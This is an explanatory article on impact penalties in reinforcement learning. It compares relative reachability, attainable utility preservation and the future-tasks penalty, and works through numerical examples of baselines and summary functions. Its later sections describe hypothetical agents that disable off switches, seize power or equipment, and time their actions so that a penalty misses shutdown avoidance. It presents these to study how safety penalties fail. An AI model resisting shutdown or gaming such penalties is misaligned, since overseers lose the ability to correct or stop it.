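# Deviation measures and aggregation in impact penalties

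## From a list of value differences to one penalty

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward to discourage the agent from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A reward function rarely covers everything its designer cares about. If it rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room but leaves out the vase on the shortest path, the robot has no reason to walk around the vase. The designer could add the vase to the reward function, then the carpet, and so on, but the list would have no natural end. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that doesn't require such a list.

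Some of these penalties measure disturbance by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the mistake at once, but the equipment stays broken, and every goal that depended on it is harder to reach. To penalise such damage, a designer picks a set of goals, works out how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one, and combines the changes into a single number. The method of combining them determines how the penalty weighs one catastrophic loss against many small changes.

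### Values and auxiliary goals

The usual model of the agent and its surroundings is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a next state, possibly with an element of chance. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. The value of a state, for a given reward function, is the largest discounted total that any policy can expect to collect from that state onwards:

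V(state) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. The value is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the rewards start one step late, the value falls to 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the reward becomes permanently unobtainable, the value falls to 0.

An auxiliary goal is a reward function other than the agent's task. The agent does not pursue it or collect its reward; the designer uses it only for measurement. Its attainable value at a state is the reward the agent could earn from there if it pursued only that goal and did so optimally. In the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, compared attainable value to the dollars a person could still make within a year by acting optimally, not the dollars already in the bank.

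The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They assumed that abilities are correlated, so an agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals will usually stay able to achieve the intended one too. An auxiliary goal can also be simply to reach a particular state, and relative reachability, an earlier penalty, uses one such goal for every state.

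*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem with measuring impact against a single goal. A simple penalty measures how hard it has become to return to one reference state. Any irreversible act makes the return impossible and drives the penalty to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without further penalty. With a large set of goals, breaking a hundred vases interferes with more goals than breaking one, so the penalty can keep growing. The designer then has a list of numbers and must decide how to combine them into one penalty.

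### Baselines and the total reward

A change in attainable value is a change relative to something, and that reference point is the baseline. Three baselines recur in the literature:

- Under the starting-state baseline, the designer compares the current state with the one in which the agent began, which also penalises changes made by other people and so gives the agent a reason to prevent them.
- Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had never acted, which can lead an agent that has rescued a vase to collect its reward and then break the vase after all.
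- Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, so that each action incurs its penalty once.

Doing nothing is not always a neutral reference point. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where inaction leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The comparison can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the moment of comparison and breaks two steps later. To catch such effects, they let both the actual and the baseline situation run on with the agent idle and compare a weighted average of the values along the way. Such refinements change the values that go into the penalty but do not determine how to combine the differences between those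 values into one number.

The penalty then enters the agent's reward in the same way whatever the baseline:

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty

The penalty weight λ (β in some papers) determines how much task reward an agent will give up to avoid a given amount of disturbance. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase and an omelette. An agent can save a little time by walking through a vase, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible. A suitable λ makes the penalty larger than the value of the time saved but smaller than the reward for the omelette. Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ reflects how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

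In practice, designers tune λ. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each test environment and kept the one that performed best. Doubling a penalty for every action and halving λ leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so a penalty's absolute size means little on its own when comparing penalties. The size of the penalty for one action relative to the penalty for another is what matters.

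### The general formula

Krakovna and colleagues observed that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty that Turner proposed, are two cases of one formula. They call the whole class value-difference measures:

penalty = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current) )

Here x runs over the auxiliary goals, Vₓ(baseline) is the attainable value of goal x in the baseline state, and Vₓ(current) is its attainable value in the state the agent has brought about. The value difference d = Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current) is positive when the agent has made the goal harder to achieve and negative when it has made the goal easier. The summary function is f, and wₓ is the weight on goal x.

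The formula first applies f to the value difference d for each goal. The two standard choices for f are the truncated difference, max(d, 0), which keeps losses and sets gains to zero, and the absolute difference, |d|, which treats a loss and a gain of the same size alike. A combining rule then merges the results. Here the rule is a weighted sum, which is a total if every weight is 1 and an average if every weight is one over the number of goals.

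If the designer added up the raw differences without applying f, an agent could offset the penalty for damaging one thing by improving something unrelated. With either standard f, no term in the sum is negative as long as the weights are nonnegative, so improvements cannot reduce the penalty for damage. Applying f before combining the differences also limits the combining rule, which cannot treat a loss of 10 and a gain of 10 differently once f has turned them into the same number.

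Weights can correct for differences in scale between reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change the best way to pursue it but makes its value differences 100 times larger, so without some correction the reward function with the largest scale would dominate the total. Weights can also express importance, since people care about some states of the world far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a system could learn such weights from human feedback. No fixed set of weights turns a sum into a maximum, so a designer who wants the penalty to equal the single largest change has to replace the sum with a different combining rule.

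*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, restates the same formula with the same pair of summary functions. It also describes a more general approach, in which the designer represents the actual world and the baseline world as two lists of numbers and chooses a measure of the distance between the lists. A weighted sum is one of many such measures, and one of the review's examples uses the largest difference instead.

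The choice of f is independent of the choice of goals. Relative reachability was proposed with the truncated difference and AUP with the absolute difference, but a designer can swap the two, and Krakovna and colleagues call the summary function "orthogonal to the other choices". This was less obvious in 2018, when the two proposals differed in their baselines, the kind of value they compared, their treatment of gains and their scaling, which made it hard to trace a difference in behaviour to any one of these.

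The separation goes back to a comment under *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The commenter, in all likelihood Victoria Krakovna, who took part in the thread as Vika, split the existing penalties into design choices that could be recombined freely. The list included the "function applied to core part of deviation measure" as a separate choice from the core part, which is the quantity being compared. The commenter planned to test different combinations against one another, and the 2019 revision of Krakovna's paper, which contains the general formula, reports such a test. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post that introduced a summary on DeepMind's safety research blog, then presented the comparison of design choices to a wider audience.

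Papers on AUP subtract in the opposite order, with the baseline second, so a positive number means a gain. Turner and colleagues write the change for one goal as |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) keeps that order. Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect for the goal if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The order makes no difference inside the absolute value bars, but it matters if f treats gains and losses differently, as max(d, 0) does. If an action destroys a goal worth 10, subtracting with the baseline first gives d = 10 and a penalty of 10, while subtracting with the action first gives −10 and a penalty of 0. With the second order, a penalty meant for losses would miss the destruction and penalize improvements instead. In what follows, d is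 always baseline minus current, and positive means loss.

### Four actions with the same penalty

For example, an agent with ten auxiliary goals can take one of four actions, or do nothing and incur no penalty. As above, each goal has a baseline value of 10, from 1 unit of reward per step forever with a discount factor of 0.9.

Action A permanently destroys one goal and leaves the other nine unchanged. Action B delays all ten goals by one step, so the value of each drops from 10 to 9. Action C doubles the reward from one goal, raising its value from 10 to 20. Action D delays five goals by one step, lowering the value of each to 9, and immediately gives an extra unit of reward for each of the other five, raising their values to 11.

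| Action | Value differences (d) | Sum of absolute differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: destroys one goal | one of 10, nine of 0 | 10 |
| B: costs every goal a little | ten of 1 | 10 |
| C: improves one goal greatly | one of −10, nine of 0 | 10 |
| D: lowers five goals, raises five | five of 1, five of −1 | 10 |

All four actions receive a penalty of 10. Averaging the differences instead of adding them gives each action a penalty of 1, so the tie remains. The designer cannot break the tie by tuning λ either, because λ multiplies all four penalties by the same amount. Suppose action A destroys a goal and earns a task reward of 6, while action B causes a short delay and earns 5.9. A high enough λ will make the agent do nothing, but no value of λ will make it prefer B to A.

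Equal penalties for A and B are defensible if only the expected loss of value matters. Suppose a designer believes that exactly one of the ten goals is right but has no idea which. B loses 1 unit of value for certain, and A has a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, so the expected loss is 1 either way. But people who build impact penalties usually care about more than expected loss. Turner and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that suboptimal actions, such as pacing the factory floor, are acceptable, but destroying value for the true task is not. Action B is close to pacing the floor, while action A carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying that value. Their motivation therefore seems to call for a higher penalty on A than a plain sum provides.

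Action C harms none of the ten goals, which raises a different doubt. A reader of Turner's 2018 post asked why accidentally helping a goal should be considered as bad as accidentally hurting it, and Turner and colleagues admit that penalising improvements seems confusing at first. Their defence depends on what an agent might do with the abilities it gains, and especially on whether people could still switch it off.

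Action D raises some of the ten values and lowers others, but their sum is 100 both before and after the action. A designer who has no idea which goal matters therefore expects to lose nothing. The absolute difference still penalizes D as much as B, which lowers all ten values. That may be right if the penalty is meant to limit how much the agent rearranges the world, but it is hard to justify if the penalty is meant to limit harm.

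## Counting only losses

Under the truncated difference, max(d, 0), action C has a penalty of 0 because it only makes one goal easier to achieve. Action D has a penalty of 5, one for each goal it delays, and the five goals it improves don't reduce it. Actions A and B cause only losses, so their penalties are still 10 each. The function is simplest to work through in relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed with it.

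### Relative reachability

Each auxiliary goal here is to reach one particular state y, and its attainable value at a state x is the reachability of y from x:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. An agent already at y needs no steps, so R is 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

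The undiscounted version sets γ to 1, so the number of steps from x to y no longer matters. R(x; y) is then the highest probability of ever reaching y from x under any policy. In a deterministic environment, this is 1 if y can be reached from x and 0 if it can't.

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

relative reachability = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max( R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0 )

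|S| is the number of states, and y runs over all of them. Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases, in which the agent can break either vase but cannot mend it. The world has four states. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that both vases are intact in the baseline, and that the agent has just broken the first one.

| State to reach | R from baseline | R from current state | d | max(d, 0) |
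| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both vases intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first broken | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.9, and dividing by four gives a penalty of 0.475. The undiscounted penalty is 0.5, because the agent can no longer reach two of the four states. If the agent breaks the second vase as well, the penalty rises to 0.7, or 0.75 without discounting. The second break adds less than the first because the first has already made half of the states unreachable.

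The two negative differences in the table are gains, because breaking one vase brings the agent a step closer to the states in which that vase is broken. If the designer added up the raw differences, these gains would offset part of the damage and lower the penalty from 0.475 to about 0.43.

Krakovna and colleagues also compare the state in which the first vase is broken with a baseline in which the second is broken instead. The agent has lost access to one state and gained access to another, so the raw differences in reachability add up to 0, but undiscounted relative reachability is 1/4. They make the same point about empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future state. An agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase might have as much empowerment as before, and a penalty on lost empowerment would then be zero.

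The exact definition is too strict in a large world, where an agent may never get back to precisely the same state even if it can reach one that differs only trivially. Krakovna and colleagues sketch a variant in which the agent receives a reward of e^(−δ) at each step, where δ is the distance between its present state and the target. The reward is 1 for an exact match and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The designer then has to choose the distance measure, which determines whether a mended vase counts as the old one.

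### The cost of reversible actions

With undiscounted reachability, a reversible action incurs no penalty. If an agent moves a chair and can certainly move it back, the agent can still reach every state it could have reached otherwise, so the move causes no loss for any goal.

Discounting makes even repairable damage count as a loss. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna responded to the objection that an agent could mend a vase it had broken. She answered that mending takes time, so the states with an intact vase are still less reachable than if the agent had walked around the vase. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value in her experiments, a break that takes ten steps to repair lowers the reachability of the intact state from 1 to about 0.90, while an irreparable break lowers it to 0.

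The choice also affects the tie between actions A and B. Suppose the ten goals are states to reach, and the designer averages the losses in undiscounted reachability. Destroying one goal then gives a penalty of 1/10, while delaying all ten gives a penalty of zero. The tie disappears even though neither the summary function nor the combining rule has changed. But the length of a delay no longer affects the penalty, so delaying all ten goals by a year is penalized no more than delaying them by a single step, provided the agent can still reach them eventually.

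Neither version accounts for the reward an agent loses in reaching a state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a state can be one step away even when taking that step incurs a large negative reward. Discounted reachability treats such a state as close.

### Rewarding value up to the baseline

The truncated difference has a second form that makes its incentives easier to see. Write V′ for the baseline value of a goal and V for its current value. Then

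max(V′ − V, 0) = V′ − min(V, V′)

If V is below V′, the minimum is V and both sides equal V′ − V. If V is at or above V′, the minimum is V′ and both sides equal 0.

Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, the agent cannot influence V′, so it can lower its penalty only by raising min(V, V′), the current value capped at the baseline level. Penalising losses is therefore the same as rewarding value up to that level. In the running example, the capped values of the ten goals add up to 100 if the agent does nothing, 90 after action A or B, 100 after C and 95 after D. Subtracting the totals for A, B, C and D from 100 gives their penalties of 10, 10, 0 and 5.

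The equivalence fails under the stepwise inaction baseline, because V′ then depends on the agent's earlier actions. An agent rewarded with min(V, V′) at every step would have a reason to keep later baselines high. It might take a plate of sushi away from someone about to eat it, to keep goals involving the sushi available. The truncated difference gives the agent no such reason, because leaving the sushi alone already incurs no penalty.

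### The future-tasks penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, arrived at the capped form by a different route. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Krakovna's example on AXRP is a dinner party for which the agent has to put flowers in the vase. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, breaking the vase wouldn't matter.

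They model this as two tasks in a row. The second begins in the state where the first ends, and its goal is unknown, so they treat every state as equally likely to be the goal. The agent would earn 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by the number of steps. Its expected reward on the second task is then the average of R(current; y) over all states y. They add this average, multiplied by a weight β, to the agent's reward for the current task.

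By itself, this extra reward encourages the agent to keep options open even when someone else is about to close them. "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" calls this an interference incentive and gives a minimal example with two states. From the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, from which it can never return. The baseline policy moves. An agent that stays can still reach both states, while one that follows the baseline can reach only the second. The agent therefore does better by departing from the baseline, even though no task calls for it, unless the second state is much more likely than the first to be the future goal (more than ten times as likely, for γ = 0.9).

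Their remedy is to add an imaginary reference agent. While the real agent works on its task, a simulation runs the baseline policy from the same starting point for the same number of steps. Both agents then set off for the future goal, the real one from the current state and the reference agent from the baseline state. Whichever arrives first has to wait, and the real agent collects its reward only when both are there. In a world without chance, if the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward for that goal is

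γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = min( R(current; y), R(baseline; y) )

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reference agent needs five steps to reach a goal. A real agent that needs two steps gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, the same as if it had needed five. If the reference agent needs two steps and the real agent needs five, the real agent again gets 0.59, but this is a loss, because it would have got 0.81 by following the baseline. If a customer eats the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent never reaches any goal involving the sushi. The real agent can't earn anything for those goals, so it has no reason to rescue the sushi.

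Averaged over all goals, the future-tasks reward equals the average reachability from the baseline minus relative reachability. The agent cannot affect the first term, because the baseline policy runs from the start of the episode, so the agent has the same incentive as under a relative reachability penalty. Naiff and Goel therefore call the approach a variant of relative reachability, equivalent to it in deterministic environments. The equivalence applies to the measure of deviation but not to the total reward, because relative reachability has the same weight at every step, while the future-tasks reward has its full weight only when the task ends and a fraction 1 − γ of that weight before then.

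*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the method as rewarding similarity to a baseline. This description is slightly loose, since an agent with far better access to every goal than the reference agent has also gets the full reward.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments the baseline policy earns at least as much future-task reward as any other policy. The proof relies on the cap. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, the real agent can at best equal the reference agent. However, the result doesn't favour the truncated difference over the absolute one. An absolute penalty is also zero along the baseline and never negative, so the baseline policy would minimise it too.

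Both the equivalence and the guarantee fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the agent has done nothing, so it is in the same state as the reference agent, and each independently needs either one step or three to reach the goal, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward for either agent alone would be about 0.81. If the reward comes only when both have reached the goal, this falls to 0.77. It would return to 0.81 if the real agent were in a state where it always needs just one step, so doing nothing is no longer the best policy. The relative reachability penalty would be zero in both states.

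The future-tasks paper illustrates the difficulty with a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and leave the vase alone in the other 90 per cent. A comparison with the average outcome cannot capture both requirements. The paper suggests using the same random events in the real and baseline runs. This is possible in a simulator, but it is unclear how to do it in the real world, and Krakovna called the suggestion "not very satisfying".

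### The case for ignoring gains

A penalty meant to prevent damage has no obvious reason to include improvements, and penalising them also obstructs changes that people want. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* gives the example of an agent whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Success makes more states reachable than inaction would. An absolute difference penalises the agent for that increase, even though the increase is the purpose of the task. The truncated difference leaves the increase out, but with discounting a small penalty remains because the states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away than they would have been.

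Unplanned benefits raise the same issue. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls a chemical plant and discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost alongside its other tasks. They would want the system to do this, and they object that an impact penalty discourages it. Truncation only partly answers this objection. It removes the penalty for any goals that the capture makes easier, but the cap also prevents the agent from being rewarded for them, so the agent is at best indifferent to capturing the carbon dioxide.

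Even with truncation, relative reachability penalizes some improvements, because it treats all states as goals, including terrible ones. An agent that eradicated a disease would make every state in which the disease still exists unreachable, and each of these losses would enter the average with the same weight as the loss of a valuable state. Weights on the states could correct for this, but somebody has to supply them. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and neutral about human values, and she named the weights on reachable options as one place where preferences could enter. Lindner and colleagues note that preferences can enter value-difference measures generally, and warn that a designer who specifies which effects are good can get this wrong, just as with any other reward function. The argument for ignoring gains is sound only if the auxiliary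 goals represent things that people would be sorry to lose.

### Increases in the agent's power

A more serious problem is that the values measure only what the agent can do, and people's options are left out. An agent that changes the locks on a building and keeps the keys may still be able to reach every state it could reach before. The people outside have lost access to the building, but no term in the sum measures their loss. Similarly, an agent that takes control of a power supply gains access to many states, and the truncated difference does not penalize those gains.

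Greater power also reduces the penalty for later damage. Naiff and Goel argue that a sufficiently powerful agent has so many available actions that it can do something drastic and still be able to achieve its goals. For example, an agent that owns a vase factory loses little when it breaks a vase.

The cap adds to the problem under the inaction baseline. Suppose a goal has a baseline value of 10, and the agent acquires machinery that raises the value it can attain to 20. Later it destroys half of what the goal depends on, and the value falls back to 10. The penalty is zero throughout because the value never drops below the baseline. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the acquisition would still carry no penalty, but the destruction would carry a penalty of 10, since the comparison would start from 20. The future-tasks paper nevertheless advises against the stepwise baseline, for an unrelated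 reason. Once an agent has opened the front door on its way to the shop, the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to close the door, even if the wind will otherwise knock over a vase inside.

Naiff and Goel report that an agent can't get around a penalty on lost abilities by building a second machine to act on its behalf, because the penalty still applies to the agent's own abilities. But the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from building the machine and gaining power through it. The main reason for counting gains as well is that a loss-only penalty doesn't discourage the agent from gaining the ability to stop people from switching it off.

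## Counting gains as well as losses

Turner and colleagues use the absolute difference, |d|, in AUP, where the penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and i runs over the auxiliary goals. An action can change these values by using up resources that other goals would have needed, or by giving the agent more control over what happens next. *Towards a New Impact Measure* counts both as impact. Improving an algorithm for one narrow job hardly changes what an agent could do for other goals, while developing a powerful general-purpose algorithm helps with almost all of them.

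### The shutdown argument

Turner and colleagues chose the absolute difference mainly because of what happens when people try to switch an agent off. Their argument has five steps:

1. If the agent does nothing, people will shut it down, so the baseline is a world in which the agent is off.
2. An agent that is off cannot earn reward for any goal, so every auxiliary goal has a baseline value of 0.
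3. If the agent disables the switch or hides in the factory, it stays on and can still pursue those goals. Compared with the baseline, all their values have risen.
4. The truncated difference sets these gains to zero. Avoiding shutdown carries no penalty, and the agent can collect its task reward only if it stays on, so it avoids shutdown however large λ is.
5. The absolute difference penalises the whole gain, and a large enough λ makes avoiding shutdown a bad bargain.

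In the running example, ten auxiliary goals are worth 10 each while the agent is on. If inaction leads to shutdown, disabling the switch gives ten value differences of −10. The truncated penalty ignores these gains and is 0, while the absolute penalty counts them and is 100. If the task also gives a reward of 1 per step forever, staying on is worth 10 to the agent. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs the absolute penalty only once, so it accepts shutdown if λ is above 0.1.

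The inaction baseline continues to compare the agent with a switched-off one at every later step. A loss-only penalty then stops working, because the baseline values are 0 and no value can fall below that. Once the agent has disabled the switch, it can break any number of vases without a penalty. The absolute penalty recurs at each step, but it also gives the agent a reason to destroy things that the auxiliary goals depend on, since lower values would bring it closer to the baseline.

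The agent should accept shutdown without seeking it, and the absolute difference penalizes both resisting shutdown and causing it. If the agent switches itself off when nobody intended to switch it off, all ten values fall from 10 to 0, and the penalty is again 100.

In the 2018 post, TurnTrout works through a case in which there is a 95 per cent chance that a human will try to shut the agent down. Each of three auxiliary goals is worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it doesn't, so disabling the switch raises the expected value of each by 0.95. The penalty is the average change divided by a reference amount of impact, here 0.5, which gives 1.9. No plan can gain more than 1 from the task, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Shutting itself down would remove only the 5 per cent chance of staying on, for a penalty of 0.1.

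The result doesn't depend on shutdown being 95 per cent likely. If the agent thinks the probability is only 0.1 per cent, the penalty for disabling the switch falls to 0.002, but the expected benefit to the task also falls, to at most 0.001. If the human then reaches for the switch, the agent's estimate rises and the penalty rises with it.

### What happens to the goals after shutdown

The second step assumes that the auxiliary goals are worth nothing once the agent is off. *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes this true by definition, because its goals are functions of what the agent does and observes, a switched-off agent observes nothing further, and an empty record scores 0.

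The argument can fail when shutdown is modelled differently. Krakovna and colleagues report that absolute penalties kept agents from disabling an off switch when shutdown ended the episode, but not in an environment where interruption left the agent stuck in place. A stuck agent can still collect reward for some goals. If a goal pays 1 per step for standing on the square where the agent is stuck, its value is 10 whether or not the agent escapes, so that goal adds nothing to the penalty for escaping.

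The sign of the auxiliary rewards also matters. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives −1 at every step while the agent is on. Its value is −10 if the agent stays on and 0 after shutdown, so avoiding shutdown counts as a loss of 10, and even a loss-only penalty would discourage it. Turner and colleagues draw their auxiliary rewards from between 0 and 1, which rules this out. Staying on can then only raise the values, so a loss-only penalty doesn't discourage it.

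### Shutdown that is more than one step away

The argument also assumes that the comparison extends far enough ahead for the baseline to include shutdown. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is on, and shutdown follows unless the agent disables the switch within its first two steps. If it disables the switch on the first step, it can receive that reward forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ. Compared with a shutdown worth 0, this would give a penalty of the same size, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 250 for γ = 0.996, the value used in their experiments.

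However, the AUP formula compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for a single step. The value of doing nothing, Q(s, ∅), assumes that the agent idles once and then pursues the auxiliary goal optimally. For a goal that pays the agent to stay on, the optimal next action is to disable the switch on the second step. The supposedly passive baseline therefore contains a disabled switch as well. Turner and colleagues put its value at γ/(1 − γ), so the penalty is only

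1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

For γ = 0.996, this is 1/250 of the intended penalty. By the definition of the reward, it should arguably be 0, because an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch is on at every step, including the first, so waiting is also worth 1/(1 − γ).

The penalty is far higher if the agent waits until the second step to disable the switch. Doing nothing at that point leads to immediate shutdown, so disabling the switch gains γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 249 for γ = 0.996. An agent that plans ahead can avoid nearly all of this penalty by acting one step earlier.

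To correct the comparison, the designer lets the agent idle for several steps in both cases, as with the vase on the conveyor belt, and then calculates what it could attain for each goal. By then the agent that disabled the switch is still on and the one that did nothing is off, so disabling the switch again receives the full penalty of 1/(1 − γ). In the experiments, agents that planned with a model of their environment made this comparison at step 9 of episodes of at most 20 steps. Agents without a model could not make it because they could not calculate where several steps of inaction would lead.

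The waiting period has to extend past the shutdown, because a comparison at step 9 doesn't protect against an agent that prevents a shutdown due at step 15. In the 2018 proposal, the designer waits until the end of the agent's plan and measures attainable value over a horizon that could be as long as a century. Turner also suggests measuring the penalty immediately after the action and using the larger of the immediate and delayed penalties, because some gains, such as a temporary self-improvement, disappear during the wait.

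The weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use removes the need to choose a single moment, but it gives distant events little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for preventing a shutdown 300 steps away is about 5 per cent of the penalty for preventing an immediate one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

### How much of AUP is the absolute value?

In a comment on Turner's post, Krakovna called the penalty on gains the biggest difference between AUP and relative reachability. Turner strongly disagreed and replied that she seemed to be thinking of AUP as a variant of her own measure.

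Turner replied that to apply relative reachability in the real world, a designer has to translate the agent's observations into states of the world, decide how different two states are, and decide which states matter. AUP can use goals defined directly on observations, so the agent needs only a model that predicts what it will observe. His example is a choice between rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach and ruining the planet while sparing what one person needs to survive. After the rotation, none of the earlier states can recur exactly, so relative reachability treats it as the greatest possible loss. But the rotation makes almost no difference to what the person can achieve, while ruining the planet makes a large difference.

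Turner is right that this is a deeper difference in principle. Krakovna's variant with approximate matches would reduce the penalty for the rotation, given a suitable distance measure. But the summary function matters more for the shutdown problem. An agent that is off cannot reach any other state, so preventing shutdown raises reachability as well as attainable value. Relative reachability with an absolute difference would penalise that gain, while AUP with a truncated difference would not.

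In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it used the absolute difference and the stepwise inaction baseline, and they attributed AUP's better results to its use of both. They still expected AUP to have other advantages, including needing less computation. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, while AUP needs one value function per auxiliary goal and worked with a few dozen goals or fewer.

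### The objection that useful change becomes costly

Krakovna's comment also raised the main objection to penalising gains, which is that doing so could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires.

Her example is the off switch. In a simple test environment, a button that ends the episode could represent a supervisor's wish to stop the agent, which the agent should respect. It could also represent an ordinary obstacle, such as a faulty door that shuts on the robot, which the agent should disable. Disabling the button has the same effect on attainable value in both cases, so the absolute difference discourages the agent from doing it even when it should. The truncated difference doesn't penalize disabling the button at all, even when it represents the supervisor's wish. To tell the cases apart, the agent would need information about where the obstacle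 came from.

A partial answer is that the gains belong to the agent. When the value of a goal doubles, as in action C, people may be better off, or the agent may have taken over equipment they were using. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so a designer who can't tell them apart has some reason to discourage both, particularly if missing an improvement is less bad than having an agent that people can no longer switch off. The argument is weaker for an agent with few abilities, because it is unlikely to be able to prevent shutdown and the penalty still obstructs its useful work.

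Another answer is that the penalty discourages impact without forbidding it. Turner proposed starting with a very small allowance for impact and raising it gradually until the agent does something useful. He argued that task-specific improvements would still fit within the allowance, because they change the values of fewer goals than general self-improvement does. But he acknowledged that designers wouldn't know which plans a larger allowance permits until they tried it, and that impatient people might raise it too far.

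It is harder to tell whether any setting allows useful work and still prevents disasters. One commenter pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure, because an agent that never acts is safe. The same commenter worried about actions that slightly raise the chance that people will switch the agent off, which any penalty on losses discourages. The absolute difference also discourages actions that lower that chance. In the example with three goals, each percentage point in either direction adds 0.02 to the penalty. Turner hoped this sensitivity would make agents careful to act in ways that people approve of, but the penalty rises just as much when an agent's good work gives people less reason to switch it off.

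### Penalising only gains in the agent's own ability

In a later review of his 2018 post, Turner described the pursuit of power as the worst part of goal-directed behaviour. He asked what would happen if an agent pursued its goal while "penalizing itself for becoming more able" to achieve it. This leads to a third kind of penalty, which counts gains and ignores losses.

Turner first considered a single auxiliary goal that pays the agent for staying on, as a rough measure of power. He rejected it because a capable agent could build a machine that limits its ability to pursue that goal while leaving it free to gain power for its real task. He therefore replaced the auxiliary goal with the task itself. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

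R(s, a) − λ · max( E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

Here R is the task reward, V and Q are the attainable values for that task, s′ is the next state if the agent takes action a, and s″ is the next state if it does nothing. The numerator is the increase in the reward the agent can expect from the next step onwards, so the agent can collect any amount of reward now without a penalty. The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. Turner divided by this loss so that the penalty wouldn't fade for a powerful agent whose attainable value is already close to its maximum. If this loss is zero, the agent idles.

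The division has the drawback of cancelling out the size of the eventual reward. Suppose that an agent is three steps from a target that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.9. Its attainable value is 0.81 now and would be 0.9 after one step towards the target. If it idles, the value stays at 0.81, so the numerator is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The denominator is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.081. The penalty is λ × 0.09/0.081, or about 1.11λ. The ratio is always 1/γ if the agent takes the best available step and that step brings no more immediate reward than idling. The penalty for one preparatory step towards seizing a factory is therefore no larger than the penalty for one step across a room. If λ is low enough to let the agent finish a long errand, it may also be low enough to let the agent finish a takeover that takes fewer steps.

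Such a penalty applies only to side effects that make the agent better at its own task. The agent can break vases and destroy equipment it has no use for without being penalized. It can also do harm that reduces its future reward or earns a large reward at once. Krakovna gives the example of a system that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The system incurs no penalty for the pandemic, which doesn't help it design viruses, but it does incur one for reading biology textbooks.

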